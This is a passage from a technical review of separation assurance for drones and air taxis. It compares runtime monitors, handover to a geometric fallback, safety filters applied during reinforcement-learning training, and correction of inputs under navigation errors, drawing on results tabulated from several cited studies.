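The monitor can instead calculate the velocity change MVP would command and hand over control when it exceeds a limit. With a limit of 2 metres per second, MVP takes over 15 seconds before the closest approach if the drones would pass 20 metres apart, but only 5 seconds before if they would pass 40 metres apart, so it has more time to resolve conflicts in which the drones would pass closer together.

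Neither trigger predicts a turn by the other aircraft. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) describes simulations in which an on-board system and a remote pilot, whose commands arrive late, share control of a drone. On average, 98% of the encounters that ended in a loss of separation involved a fast intruder turning towards the drone.

The monitor could also hand over control when traffic is unfamiliar, meaning that the policy's observation differs too much from those in training. The simplest version checks whether each input, such as the number of nearby aircraft, lies within the range seen in training, but this misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. A second neural network could detect those, but it would be as hard to certify as the policy. Unfamiliar traffic is also not always dangerous, and the policy can fail in familiar traffic.

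A monitor can also hand control to MVP when the policy disagrees with it. But designers use a policy because it may do better than MVP, for example by slowing down before there is any conflict, and handing over at every disagreement would remove that benefit. A narrower rule would hand over only if a conflict exists and the policy's command reduces the predicted passing distance.

### How late the switch may come

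Suppose the two drones are closing at 20 metres per second and would pass 20 metres apart, and the policy does nothing about the conflict. MVP then takes over in one drone, and the other flies straight on. The table assumes that the drone MVP controls can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared at most, and that MVP gives its command only once.

| Handover before closest approach | Time until loss of separation | MVP's sideways command | Turn | Passing distance |
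|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 27.7 s | 1 m/s | 6° | 50 m |
| 10 s | 7.7 s | 3 m/s | 17° | 47 m |
| 5 s | 2.7 s | 6 m/s | 31° | 39 m |

If the handover comes 10 seconds before the closest approach, MVP can make up the missing 3 metres by updating its command. With only 5 seconds left, the two aircraft would pass 41 metres apart even if the drone accelerated sideways as hard as possible the whole time. To keep 50 metres of separation, the drone would have to start accelerating about 6.1 seconds before the closest approach.

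Delays increase the required threshold. If position reports arrive once a second and one gets lost, the monitor may detect the problem two seconds late, so the threshold has to be at least 8 seconds. Measurement errors and gusts increase it further. If both drones fell back at 5 seconds and accelerated away from each other, they would pass about 54 metres apart, but there is no guarantee that both will do so.

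A late handover also leaves MVP with only the conflicts that the policy has failed to resolve, and with less time to resolve them than in ordinary traffic. MVP's loss rate in standard simulations may therefore not apply to the fallback, so designers have to test it in simulations that start at the moment of handover.

If MVP takes over early, say 30 seconds before the closest approach, conflicts are easy for it to resolve, but it ends up resolving nearly all of them. The learned policy can then help only by spacing out traffic before conflicts arise. That may still be useful, but it is a much smaller task than most of these policies learn.

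*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how to measure this trade-off. An aircraft had to stay inside a permitted area in random winds, and a recovery controller could take over near the boundary. Varying the trigger's distance from the boundary gives a curve of how often the recovery controller takes over against how often the aircraft leaves the area. A learned trigger did better than one set at a fixed distance.

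Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, also used learning to decide when to switch. In simulations with aircraft models, their method let the untrusted controller fly for longer than existing methods did, while still guaranteeing safety. Such a guarantee depends on knowing which situations the trusted controller can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on switching rules. Nobody can calculate exactly which situations MVP can recover from when several aircraft are around.

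### When control returns

If the monitor hands control back too early, the two controllers can undo each other's turns. Suppose it hands control back as soon as the predicted passing distance reaches 50 metres. MVP turns the drone for one second and the conflict disappears. The policy then turns back to its old course for one second and the conflict returns. After 20 seconds of this, MVP needs a velocity change of almost 1.8 metres per second to resolve the conflict, up from 1 metre per second at the start.

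In the air taxi simulations of Zongo and Wei, an aircraft using MVP resumes its original course and speed only after passing its closest point to the other aircraft, and only if doing so would not create a new conflict within the look-ahead time. A monitor can apply the same test to the learned policy's next command before returning control to the policy.

*SWIFT-Nav* (2025) describes general remedies for rapid switching between modes in a drone that flies among obstacles. These include different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, a minimum time in each mode, and a requirement that the reason for switching persist for several steps in a row. Unlike a system with a geometric fallback, the drone normally follows a geometric line, and the learned policy takes over near hazards.

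With MVP as the fallback, these delays should apply only to returning control to the learned policy. If the monitor waited three seconds when it should have handed over with 10 seconds left, MVP's command would rise from 3 to 4.3 metres per second.

### Neighbours under different controllers

MVP's implicit coordination disappears if one aircraft has fallen back to MVP and the other is still flying its policy.

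Suppose MVP takes over in one drone 10 seconds before the closest approach and moves it sideways at 3 metres per second. If the other drone's policy moves it to the same side at the same speed, the predicted passing distance stays at 20 metres. A second later, MVP must add another 3.3 metres per second. The drone can get clear of a neighbour that moves steadily only if it has enough time and speed.

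Some evidence suggests that drones following a written rule can share airspace with drones using learned policies. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* simulated two fleets of ten delivery drones each over a Dallas suburb. The drones flew fixed routes and could change only their speed, and an approach within 100 metres counted as a near mid-air collision. When both fleets had the same type of drone, there were 0.53 near mid-air collisions per run if both followed the rule, 0.30 if both used learned policies, and 0.14 if one fleet followed the rule and the other used learned policies. The mixed fleets also finished their flights about two minutes sooner than the two learned ones.

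However, the learned policy had trained for 2,500 runs alongside the rule it was later tested with, and the drones could not turn towards the same side. A policy trained only with copies of itself has not been trained with neighbours that switch to MVP mid-conflict. A designer could include such switches in training.

Many aircraft may also fall back at once. They run copies of the same network and monitor, so a storm, unusual traffic or a shared fault could trigger the switch in all of them. The fallback then has to manage all the traffic that the policy was managing. Chen and colleagues' written rule, for example, met the collision target with only four flights per scheduling window, while the learned policy handled seven, so the rule could not have taken over safely.

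That rule was weak, and MVP might do better, but any fallback that can handle less traffic than the policy has the same problem. The operator can either limit traffic to what the fallback can handle, which gives up the policy's gain in capacity, or accept much higher risk during a mass fallback. Stopping take-offs helps only gradually, because aircraft already in the air still have to finish their flights.

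*Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) argues that implicit coordination is not enough for conflicts among several aircraft in medium and heavy traffic. It proposes a protocol in which nearby aircraft negotiate at every step who may use which piece of airspace. The aircraft would then depend on radio messages and lose implicit coordination, one of MVP's main advantages.

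### MVP with inaccurate data

The calculations above assume exact positions and speeds. Rahman and colleagues tested how errors affect MVP, using pairs of drones that each had a 50-metre protected zone. Position reports came once a second, and one in five was lost.

The hardest cases were drones flying almost in parallel. In one test, both flew at 20 knots on paths 2 degrees apart that would have led to an exact collision. They started about 58 metres apart and closed at only 0.36 metres per second, so position errors of several metres could hide which way they were moving relative to each other. MVP still kept them at least 50 metres apart in more than 98% of runs. A method that makes the smallest velocity change needed to leave the velocity obstacle failed in about 96%. MVP did better because it pushes directly away from the predicted closest point, and each push makes the next calculation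 less ambiguous.

A failure rate of up to 2% is still high for a fallback on shared routes, where nearly parallel flight is common. The real rate could be higher, because Rahman and colleagues intended a position error of up to 30 metres at 95% confidence, but the standard deviation they give for each direction, 6.1 metres, corresponds to about 15 metres.

The difference matters in the head-on example. The drones would pass 20 metres apart, and position errors can make the other drone appear to pass on the wrong side. This happens in about 1% of single calculations with a standard deviation of 6.1 metres, and in about 12% with 12.3 metres, which matches the intended error. MVP then pushes the drone the wrong way until a later report corrects it. Thirty seconds before the closest approach, this has little effect, but at 5 seconds it could use up most of the remaining time.

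A late switch also leaves fewer chances to detect a conflict. Rahman and colleagues calculated the probability of missing a conflict when two drones would pass 45 metres apart. It was 0.319% with a look-ahead time of 5 seconds, 0.089% with 6 seconds and 0.025% with 7 seconds. A pass at that distance is a shallow intrusion, and deeper conflicts are much harder to miss.

A longer look-ahead time and a larger protected zone compensate for errors but use up airspace. Neither helps if satellite navigation fails altogether, because the policy, the monitor and MVP all use the same positions. ASTM therefore requires a separate component that checks incoming data for consistency before they reach the monitor and the fallback.

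### What MVP costs in energy

The energy used for avoidance manoeuvres matters most for electric aircraft, which carry little in reserve. In Zongo and Wei's air taxi simulations, most flights needed very little extra energy but a few needed a great deal, so the 95th percentile is the useful figure for planning. Depending on the traffic, it ranged from 3.84% to 5.30% extra energy, and 1 flight in 20 exceeded it.

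Zongo and Wei conclude that a reserve of 4 to 5% covers the vast majority of cases. At the highest density, 60 aircraft in the area, even a 5% reserve is slightly too small for more than 1 flight in 20.

The figures probably also understate the extra energy used. Zongo and Wei divide each flight's energy by the distance it actually flew, so a flight that made a 10% detour at its most efficient speed would show no extra energy. They also simulated only cruising flight, although hovering and climbing need more power.

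These simulations start much like a mass fallback, because MVP receives all the aircraft at once. With 10 aircraft, 13% were already in conflict at the start, and with 60 aircraft, 62% were. There were no near mid-air collisions, which is encouraging, but the aircraft started well spaced and had perfect information. After a late handover, MVP would have to command larger changes of speed and course, which would probably use more energy. An operator who relies on a fallback should therefore set the energy reserve using simulations that start at the handover.

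### Published systems

Few designs let a geometric method take over from a neural separation policy, and none of the air traffic studies discussed so far reports how often this happens. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) acknowledges that its learned system fails relatively often and needs a monitor, but only outlines how one might work. Aziz and Wei rely on airliners' existing collision-avoidance systems as the last resort. Most other designs correct or restrict the policy's commands without switching to another controller.

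The closest working example uses a table rather than a geometric method. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the tables behind ACAS X are too large for current aircraft computers. Even a heavily reduced version for drones takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers trained small networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified, open-source versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They then checked the networks at every point in the tables and stored the correct answers wherever a network was wrong. The software checks this list first and uses the network only for situations not on the list. The best networks were right on at least 97% of the points. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller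 than the original table for turns, and more than 10 times smaller for climbs and descents.

This guarantees agreement with the original at every point in the table, but not between the points. It also requires a table of correct answers, which does not exist for a policy that handles many aircraft at once. The network can at best match the table, so its only advantage is its smaller size.

The remaining 3% of points can't be read as an override rate in flight, because the network's errors probably lie where the correct advice changes from one manoeuvre to another, and aircraft in conflict may spend more than 3% of their time there. Counting time steps can also understate how much a system relies on its fallback. If a fallback takes over for the only conflict in a half-hour flight, and that conflict lasts 30 seconds, it overrides the policy in 1.7% of the time steps but in 100% of the conflicts.

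## Training the policy with the safety layer switched on

A designer can add a safety layer to a finished policy or train the policy with the layer switched on. Adding it afterwards is simpler, and the same layer then works with any policy. But the policy trained in a simulator where the aircraft flew every command unchanged. Once the layer changes some commands, the aircraft gets into situations that were rare in training, and the policy may keep repeating a command that the layer keeps correcting.

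Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of training with a safety filter in simulation, using a small Crazyflie drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight inside a box slightly too small for it, so the filter often had to act. A policy trained without the filter scored 222 out of 250 with the filter off and 200 with it on. Training with the filter raised the filtered score to as much as 214 and made the commands less jerky. But a policy trained this way can come to rely on the filter.

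### What training records

After each step, the training program stores the observation, the command, the reward and the next observation. With a safety filter, it can store either the policy's own command or the corrected one.

In the example of the two drones, a turn is safe if it is at least about 6 degrees right or about 13.5 degrees left. A filter that picks the nearest safe turn changes every command between roughly 4 degrees left and 6 degrees right to a 6-degree right turn. If the policy commands 3 degrees left, which would bring the drones within about 4 metres of each other, the drone turns 6 degrees right instead and passes safely.

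If the program stores the policy's own command instead of the safety layer's correction, the training data pairs a near-collision course with the reward for a safe pass. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing, where several unsafe commands lead to the same safe one and earn the same reward. The reward then gives the policy no reason to prefer the safe turn.

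If the program stores the corrected command, the record is accurate but doesn't show what the policy's own command would have done. Storing the corrected command also breaks the assumption, made by on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, that the current policy chose the stored commands. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore store the policy's own command for these algorithms. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic can learn from commands that came from elsewhere, so they can use either command.

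A designer can also store the policy's own command and deduct points whenever the layer changes it. The unsafe left turn then scores worse than the safe right turn, although the drone flies the same path in both cases.

### How a policy comes to depend on the layer

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues compared these options by training 880 policies, ten for each set-up. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the safety layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target.

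The table gives the results for two-dimensional docking with proximal policy optimisation and a layer that hands control to a backup controller. After training, Hamilton and colleagues tested every policy with the layer on and with it off.

| Training set-up | Docked, layer on | Docked, layer off | Steps that broke a limit, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No layer, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
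| Layer, own command stored | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Layer, own command stored, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Layer, corrected command stored | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The third policy had learned to fly too fast and let the layer slow it down. Without the layer, it broke a limit in two-thirds of its steps, though it docked almost as often, so its success rate alone did not show this dependence. With a different version of the layer, which simulates the backup manoeuvre ahead of time, the success rate of such policies also fell, from 92% to 34%. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies become dependent only sometimes, and partly by chance, because training runs that differed only in their random numbers gave different results.

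The intervention penalty was only 0.001 points per step, compared with 1 point for docking, but it removed nearly all the violations in the table. It did not always work, since with the simulating layer, penalised policies docked 73% of the time with the layer on and 46% with it off.

Hamilton and colleagues judge training without a safety layer, but with a penalty for violations, to be the most effective set-up overall. When violations during training are unacceptable, they recommend training with the layer and a penalty for interventions. However, their ranking includes performance with the layer off, and an aircraft would normally fly with it on. The ranking is also based partly on soft actor-critic, which almost never docked in any set-up in the published two-dimensional results. The reward values had been chosen for the other algorithm.

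Later experiments found stronger dependence on the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with a filter and no penalty succeeded in 98.8% of them with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. That was worse than the 51.4% achieved by a policy trained with neither a filter nor penalties. Training with the filter and adding penalties for unsafe commands and for the size of the filter's corrections raised success without the filter to 92.7%.

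Policies for several robots can fail almost every time when the filter is removed. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three robots to cross a simulated arena with four obstacles, using soft actor-critic and a filter that prevented every collision. When the trained policy was tested without the filter, 98.3% of runs included a collision. They attribute this to action aliasing and to a gap in the training data. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collision situations, so the policy had no experience of getting out of them.

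### Keeping the same filter in use

A policy's dependence on the filter doesn't reduce performance if the filter never fails and is never removed. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, meaning one that changes a command only if it would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Such a filter leaves a policy that always stays safe unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available during training. The filter corrects any other policy so that it also flies safely, which means it can't outperform the best safe policy. The best policy with the filter on therefore performs exactly as well as the best safe policy, and training needs no safety penalty.

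In experiments with a simulated car, a filter that checked each command by simulating ahead allowed no violations during training, and the final scores matched or exceeded those of policies trained without a filter. Two more recent designs also keep a filter on during both training and flight. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) stresses that the filter must be the same in training and in use, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid needless overrides.

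Dense air traffic doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. Nobody can calculate the largest safe set for many aircraft, and the pairwise filters that designers use instead can leave no safe command when a third aircraft is close. The proof also assumes a fixed environment, but aircraft that learn together keep changing it for one another. A policy that relies on the filter is therefore most dangerous in the situations the filter handles worst.

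Testing with the filter on will not reveal the problem. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained four policies with the filter on, using different weights on the correction penalty, then tested each policy with and without the filter.

| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

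The first three policies are hard to tell apart with the filter on. Without it, the first two fail almost completely, while the third scores the same. Even the policies with the highest penalties broke some limits without the filter, so a good score in that test does not show that the filter is unnecessary. A designer should test policies in simulation with and without the filter, and record violations as well as scores.

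The benefit of training with the filter also looks smaller against a better baseline. A policy trained without the filter but with a suitable penalty for violations scored 210.3 once the filter was on, while the best of the four policies scored 214.1. This difference is well within the spread of the results. On a real drone, the scores were 311.7 and 316.1 out of 375. The clearer gain was during training, when violations fell from at least 67% of simulated steps to about 0.2%. That reduction matters much more when training on real aircraft than in a simulator.

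### Teaching the policy to make the filter's corrections

Gadipudi and colleagues reduce the policy's dependence on the filter in two steps. They first switch to an algorithm that learns only from commands the robots actually flew, so it never assigns a value to an unsafe command that the filter had replaced. This change alone cut the share of runs with collisions from 98.3% to 8.0% when the filter was off. Then they fill the gap in the data with artificial situations in which robots are close to each other or to an obstacle and moving towards it. The filter calculates a safe command for each situation, and training adjusts the policy to give the same command, a method called distillation. No robot has to fly these situations, so training stays free of collisions.

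The resulting policies used only local observations and had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs without a filter. At 95% confidence, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 runs. When Gadipudi and colleagues put 16 robots in the arena instead of the three used in training, 7% of runs included a collision, compared with 100% without distillation. They also flew the policies on three to five real Crazyflie drones, and in 17 of 18 flights all the drones reached their goals without contact.

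They prove a bound on the collision risk, but it applies only to robots that can change velocity instantly, and only if the artificial situations cover those the robots will meet. For robots with inertia, they rely on measurements. An air taxi that can't stop in the air is a harder case, so for aircraft, distillation is better used to make a filtered policy less reliant on its filter than to justify removing the filter.

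### A filter that starts halfway through training

Choi and colleagues trained policies for small drones and air taxis that always fly with a pairwise filter. They worried that the filter would restrict exploration so much that the policy never learned to reach its goals efficiently, so they used no filter and no safety penalty for the first half of training. They then switched the filter on and gradually raised its safety distance from zero to the full value, letting the policy adapt as the filter intervened earlier and earlier.

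They also added a penalty to discourage crowding. It depends on the range beyond which a neighbour can stay clear without help (4,600 feet for a safety distance of 2,200 feet). With one neighbour inside the range, the filter can deal with it and there is no penalty. If there are two or more, each one that is getting closer adds

(range − distance) × distance × closing speed

to the penalty. At a constant closing speed this is largest at half the range, here 2,300 feet, so the penalty grows almost until the neighbour reaches the safety distance. It doesn't penalise the policy for losing separation or for triggering the filter.

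To find out which parts mattered, Choi and colleagues trained nine versions for simulated drones and tested all of them with the filter on. The table shows how many waypoints each drone reached and the share of cases with more than one neighbour inside the range, which they call conflicts and this report calls close groupings. Each drone had two waypoints in the four-drone tests, as in training, and three in the six-drone tests.

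| Filter in training | Penalty in training | Waypoints, 4 drones | Groupings, 4 drones | Waypoints, 6 drones | Groupings, 6 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.62 | 8.7% | 2.11 | 21.9% |
| None | Too close | 1.67 | 7.1% | 2.06 | 19.7% |
| None | Grouping | 1.76 | 6.6% | 2.26 | 19.7% |
| No gradual introduction | None | 1.58 | 7.2% | 2.20 | 17.1% |
| Gradual | None | 1.75 | 5.3% | 2.33 | 16.9% |
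| Gradual | Too close | 1.67 | 5.9% | 2.27 | 17.0% |
| Gradual | Outside the pairwise safe set | 1.71 | 5.3% | 2.32 | 15.8% |
| Gradual | Every intervention, by size | 1.26 | 2.7% | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Gradual | Grouping | 1.78 | 5.4% | 2.42 | 15.1% |

Penalising every intervention gave by far the fewest groupings, but the drones reached only 1.26 of their two waypoints on average, compared with 1.78 under the grouping penalty. This is probably because a filter also acts on passes that it can easily make safe. A policy penalised for these passes learns to stay away from other drones altogether, so it can't reach waypoints that others are using. Choi and colleagues had tuned the weight of each penalty, so a badly chosen weight doesn't fully explain the result.

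Gadipudi and colleagues found the same side effect when they adapted the method of Yang and colleagues to several robots. With four obstacles in the arena, robots trained with the method's penalties reached between 0 and 12% of their goals. Removing the filter wasn't the cause, because the robots also reached almost no goals with the filter on.

Introducing the filter gradually raised the number of waypoints reached from 1.58 to 1.75. Without the gradual schedule, the policy trained with the filter reached fewer waypoints than the one trained without it. The schedule starts the filter late and gradually increases the safety distance, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

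The grouping penalty added little for these drones. Compared with the gradual filter alone, it raised the waypoints reached from 1.75 to 1.78 with four drones and from 2.33 to 2.42 with six, but lowered them from 2.78 to 2.71 with three. With the "too close" penalty and four drones, the version trained with the filter and its counterpart both reached 1.67 waypoints, and the filtered version was slightly slower. This contradicts Choi and colleagues' statement that versions trained with the filter beat their counterparts on every measure.

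The filter kept the drones separated in all nine versions, except in runs that began with drones already too close. In a separate test with eight drones, the full method again had no losses of separation, while a simpler barrier filter and a method that learns its own barrier function each left drones too close together about 9% of the time.

### Air taxis in merging and crossing traffic

The air taxis were a harder test because they turn slowly and cannot stop. Choi and colleagues simulated two scenarios based on expected peak demand in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a required separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 metres). In one, eight air taxis from different places merged into a single corridor. In the other, 16 air taxis flew along two crossing corridors. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times with three policies, and they state on their poster that the filter was on for all three.

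| Scenario | Training | Average travel time | Time too close | Close groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and grouping penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Filter and grouping penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

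The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. Such large savings probably come from missing fewer waypoints. If the filter pushes an air taxi off course just before a waypoint, the taxi has to circle back and try again. At the maximum turn rate of 0.1 radians per second, a full circle takes about 63 seconds, so the 225 seconds saved in merging traffic correspond to three or four circles per flight.

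"Time too close" is the share of recorded moments with a loss of separation, which Choi and colleagues call a near-collision. It was never zero because the filter guards only against the most urgent neighbour, and avoiding that aircraft can bring an air taxi too close to another.

The policy trained with the filter but without the penalty had the most losses of separation in crossing traffic, more than twice as many as the policy trained without the filter. Choi and colleagues don't explain this, but close groupings may help explain it. This policy flew faster routes than the one trained without a filter and got into close groupings almost twice as often, 3.8% against 2.1%. It had little reason to learn to avoid them, because the filter handled single neighbours, no penalty discouraged getting close to a second, and training involved only four aircraft, compared with 16 in the test. Adding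 the grouping penalty cut the groupings to 1.6% and the losses by more than half. Choi and colleagues observe that the air taxis then spread out over a wider area around the crossing.

Groupings can't be the whole explanation. In merging traffic the same policy also had the most groupings, but it had fewer losses than the policy trained without the filter. Air taxis approach one another much more slowly in a merge than at a crossing, because they end up flying in much the same direction, and this may give the filter time to deal with them one by one. Chance may also play a part, since Choi and colleagues ran each policy only 25 times and report no spread.

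Even the best figures are far from what an operator could accept. If the percentages are shares of flying time, each air taxi in crossing traffic was too close to another for about 0.4 seconds per flight with the full method, and for about one second without the penalty. The tests also omit two comparisons that would help a designer. The first is with a policy trained with the grouping penalty but no filter, which would show whether training with the filter is worthwhile. That policy came close to the full method in the four-drone test. The second is with a geometric method such as MVP.

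Choi and colleagues also flew three real Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. With the full method, all three finished in 12.95 seconds. When the policy had been trained without the filter, the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint because others were passing through it. That drone had to come round again, and the flight took 25.29 seconds. This illustrates how a filter and a policy that never trained with it can work against each other, but Choi and colleagues report only one flight time for each policy. A motion-capture system supplied the positions and a single laptop ran the policies for all three drones, so the test did not cover on-board sensors or lost messages.

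### Raising the traffic density step by step

A curriculum is a training schedule that gets harder over time, such as one that increases the safety distance or starts with light traffic and adds aircraft. In dense traffic, the random commands a policy gives early in training cause so many conflicts at once that training can hardly link each loss of separation to the command that caused it. Chen and colleagues' policy settled much sooner when their scheduler let fewer flights through.

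*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* uses a curriculum that starts with sparse traffic and mild penalties. As the policy passes each stage, the traffic gets denser, the thresholds for a loss of separation tighten and the safety penalties increase. The action mask stays the same throughout, so, unlike in the schedule of Choi and colleagues, the policy never has to adapt to a different safety layer.

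The study reports that the curriculum cut training steps by about 14% and near mid-air collisions in the densest traffic by about 59%. The 59% is a doubtful measure of the curriculum's effect, because the study also gives it as the difference between the complete system and the next-best method, and attributes that gain to a policy that can keep several different manoeuvres available. A comparison with the same policy trained without the curriculum would separate the two effects.

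A curriculum also has to end at the right density. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended training at the highest density expected in service, which a curriculum can reach gradually. But a policy that spends its last stage only in heavy traffic may lose skills it learned in light traffic, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *FAITH* reduces this problem in its filter networks by keeping earlier unsafe and borderline experience in the training data. An air traffic designer could similarly mix some light-traffic runs into every later stage, then test the finished policy at every density it will meet.

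## Correcting the policy's inputs instead of its commands

A safety filter changes the policy's command but not its observation. A designer can instead correct the observation and let the aircraft fly whatever the policy then commands. Zongo and Wei compared the two approaches in the delivery-drone study that supplied the barrier formula discussed earlier. They gave the drones wrong satellite-navigation positions, as can happen in cities, where buildings block and reflect the signals. Filtering the commands made no measurable difference to the number of near mid-air collisions, while correcting the observations cut it by about 90%.

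### Two uses of one worst case

The policy had trained only on accurate positions. Zongo and Wei ran each setting 100 times in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. In each run, about 65 drones flew crossing and merging routes and could change only their speed, once a second. An approach within 100 metres counted as a near mid-air collision.

A number between 0 and 1 set the severity of the navigation errors. At 1, each position could be wrong by up to 60 metres east–west and 60 metres north–south, and each speed by up to 2 metres per second. At 0.5, these limits were halved. Headings stayed accurate because drones were assumed to get them from a compass and inertial sensors. Within the limits, a simulated attacker chose the errors that best hid danger, making gaps look wider and approaching drones seem to be moving apart.

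The severity of the errors is unknown in flight, so the designer has to assume a level. Both methods then compute the most dangerous traffic that fits the observation. They move each pair of drones towards each other by the largest assumed error and raise their closing speed. At an assumed level of 0.7, each drone moves 42 metres along each axis, which shortens an east–west gap by 84 metres.

The command filter tests the policy's command on this worst-case traffic and replaces the command if it fails the barrier condition. Input correction feeds the worst-case traffic to the policy and changes nothing else. The table shows the gap the policy receives when two drones are actually 200 metres apart on an east–west route and the assumed level is 0.7.

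| True severity | Gap in the satellite data | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 m | 116 m |
| 0.5 | 260 m | 176 m |
| 1 | 320 m | 236 m |

With perfect navigation, the policy reacts to a drone that seems to be almost at the 100-metre limit. At the highest severity, the correction is too small and the gap still looks 36 metres wider than it is.

### Results with poor and with perfect navigation

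The next table gives near mid-air collisions per run, with and without input correction at an assumed level of 0.7.

| True severity | Policy alone | With input correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average of all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The correction also raised the average smallest distance between drones from 250 to 375 metres. With an assumed level of 0.1, it helped little once the true severity reached 0.25, and with a level of 1.0 it caused more near mid-air collisions than the policy alone when navigation was perfect. The 90% figure comes from the best of five assumed levels, all compared on the same traffic scenarios, so a designer who must choose the level in advance may gain less.

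The increase from 0.02 to 0.08 with perfect navigation means 8 near mid-air collisions in 100 runs instead of 2. If these events were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. If the increase is real, it matters a great deal, because most flights may have good navigation. If navigation is either perfect or degraded at level 0.25, leaving the correction on prevents more near mid-air collisions than it causes only when more than about a quarter of the runs have degraded navigation. Switching the correction on only when the satellite receiver reports poor accuracy would help with reflected signals, but not with an attacker whose false signals look accurate.

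Zongo and Wei attribute the increase to excessive caution. The printed formula may also contribute, because it always moves the drones by the full assumed error, even when they are closer together than that along one axis. For example, two drones 120 metres apart east–west and 50 metres apart north–south would appear 36 metres apart east–west and 34 metres apart north–south after the correction, with their north–south order reversed. On crossing routes, a drone still approaching the crossing could therefore seem to have passed it. The code may handle this case differently.

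The command filter did not significantly change the number of near mid-air collisions at any assumed level. At levels up to 0.7, it overrode relatively few commands because the policy's commands usually passed the check. At 1.0, with small true errors, it overrode nearly all of them. At least one command almost always passed, so a lack of safe options doesn't explain why the filter failed to reduce collisions.

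### Does overriding break up the policy's plans?

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to time horizons. The barrier condition looks only one second ahead, while the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds, for example by slowing a little now so that another drone can cross first. Overriding the policy's command interrupts such a maneuver, whereas correcting its observations lets it complete the maneuver using more cautious data.

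Their main evidence comes from varying the weight that the barrier formula gives to closing speed. They tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. A longer time makes the filter react earlier to fast-approaching drones. The number of near mid-air collisions was moderate at 1 second, close to that of the unfiltered policy at 10, and higher than that at 20. Input correction gave about the same result at all four weights, because the 84-metre shift matters far more than the small change in speed.

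A high weight can cause needless overrides. For example, two drones fly at 20 metres per second on routes that cross at right angles, one 150 metres from the crossing and the other 350 metres. They will pass about 141 metres apart, outside the 100-metre limit. With a weight of 20 seconds, the barrier value is −65,000, so the filter classes the pair as unsafe and commands both drones to slow down. They still pass 141 metres apart if they slow down equally, but if only the leading drone slows down, two such commands reduce the passing distance to about 90 metres, below the limit.

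This supports the claim that overrides can spoil a good plan, but the problem comes as much from the formula as from overriding. The formula penalises closing speed without calculating how far apart the drones will pass. MVP calculates that distance first and would not intervene for this pair.

Replacing nearly every command at an assumed level of 1.0 did not make the drones noticeably less safe, as it should have if overrides broke up useful plans. The improvement at the lowest weight also suggests that a better-designed command filter would have helped.

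The experiment also handicapped the command filter by giving it only three commands to choose from, so it could not make small corrections, and by pairing it with a policy that had never trained with it. Input correction used the same commands and policy, so these handicaps can't explain the whole gap, but they probably hurt the filter more. Choi and colleagues' air taxis, for example, flew faster routes when the policy had trained with the filter on.

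Zongo and Wei leave comparisons with stronger methods, such as filters based on reachability analysis, to future work. They also did not measure the extra flight time, although they expect drones with corrected inputs to slow down earlier and more often. A useful baseline would be the same policy trained with a limit of about 184 metres instead of 100, since the correction mostly makes other drones look 84 metres closer.

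MVP coped well with the position errors that Rahman and colleagues simulated, but those errors were random and averaged out to zero, so later position reports corrected earlier mistakes. With a steady error, such as one drone always appearing 30 metres to the right of its true position, MVP can keep pushing the other drone the wrong way.

### Command filters that allow for position errors

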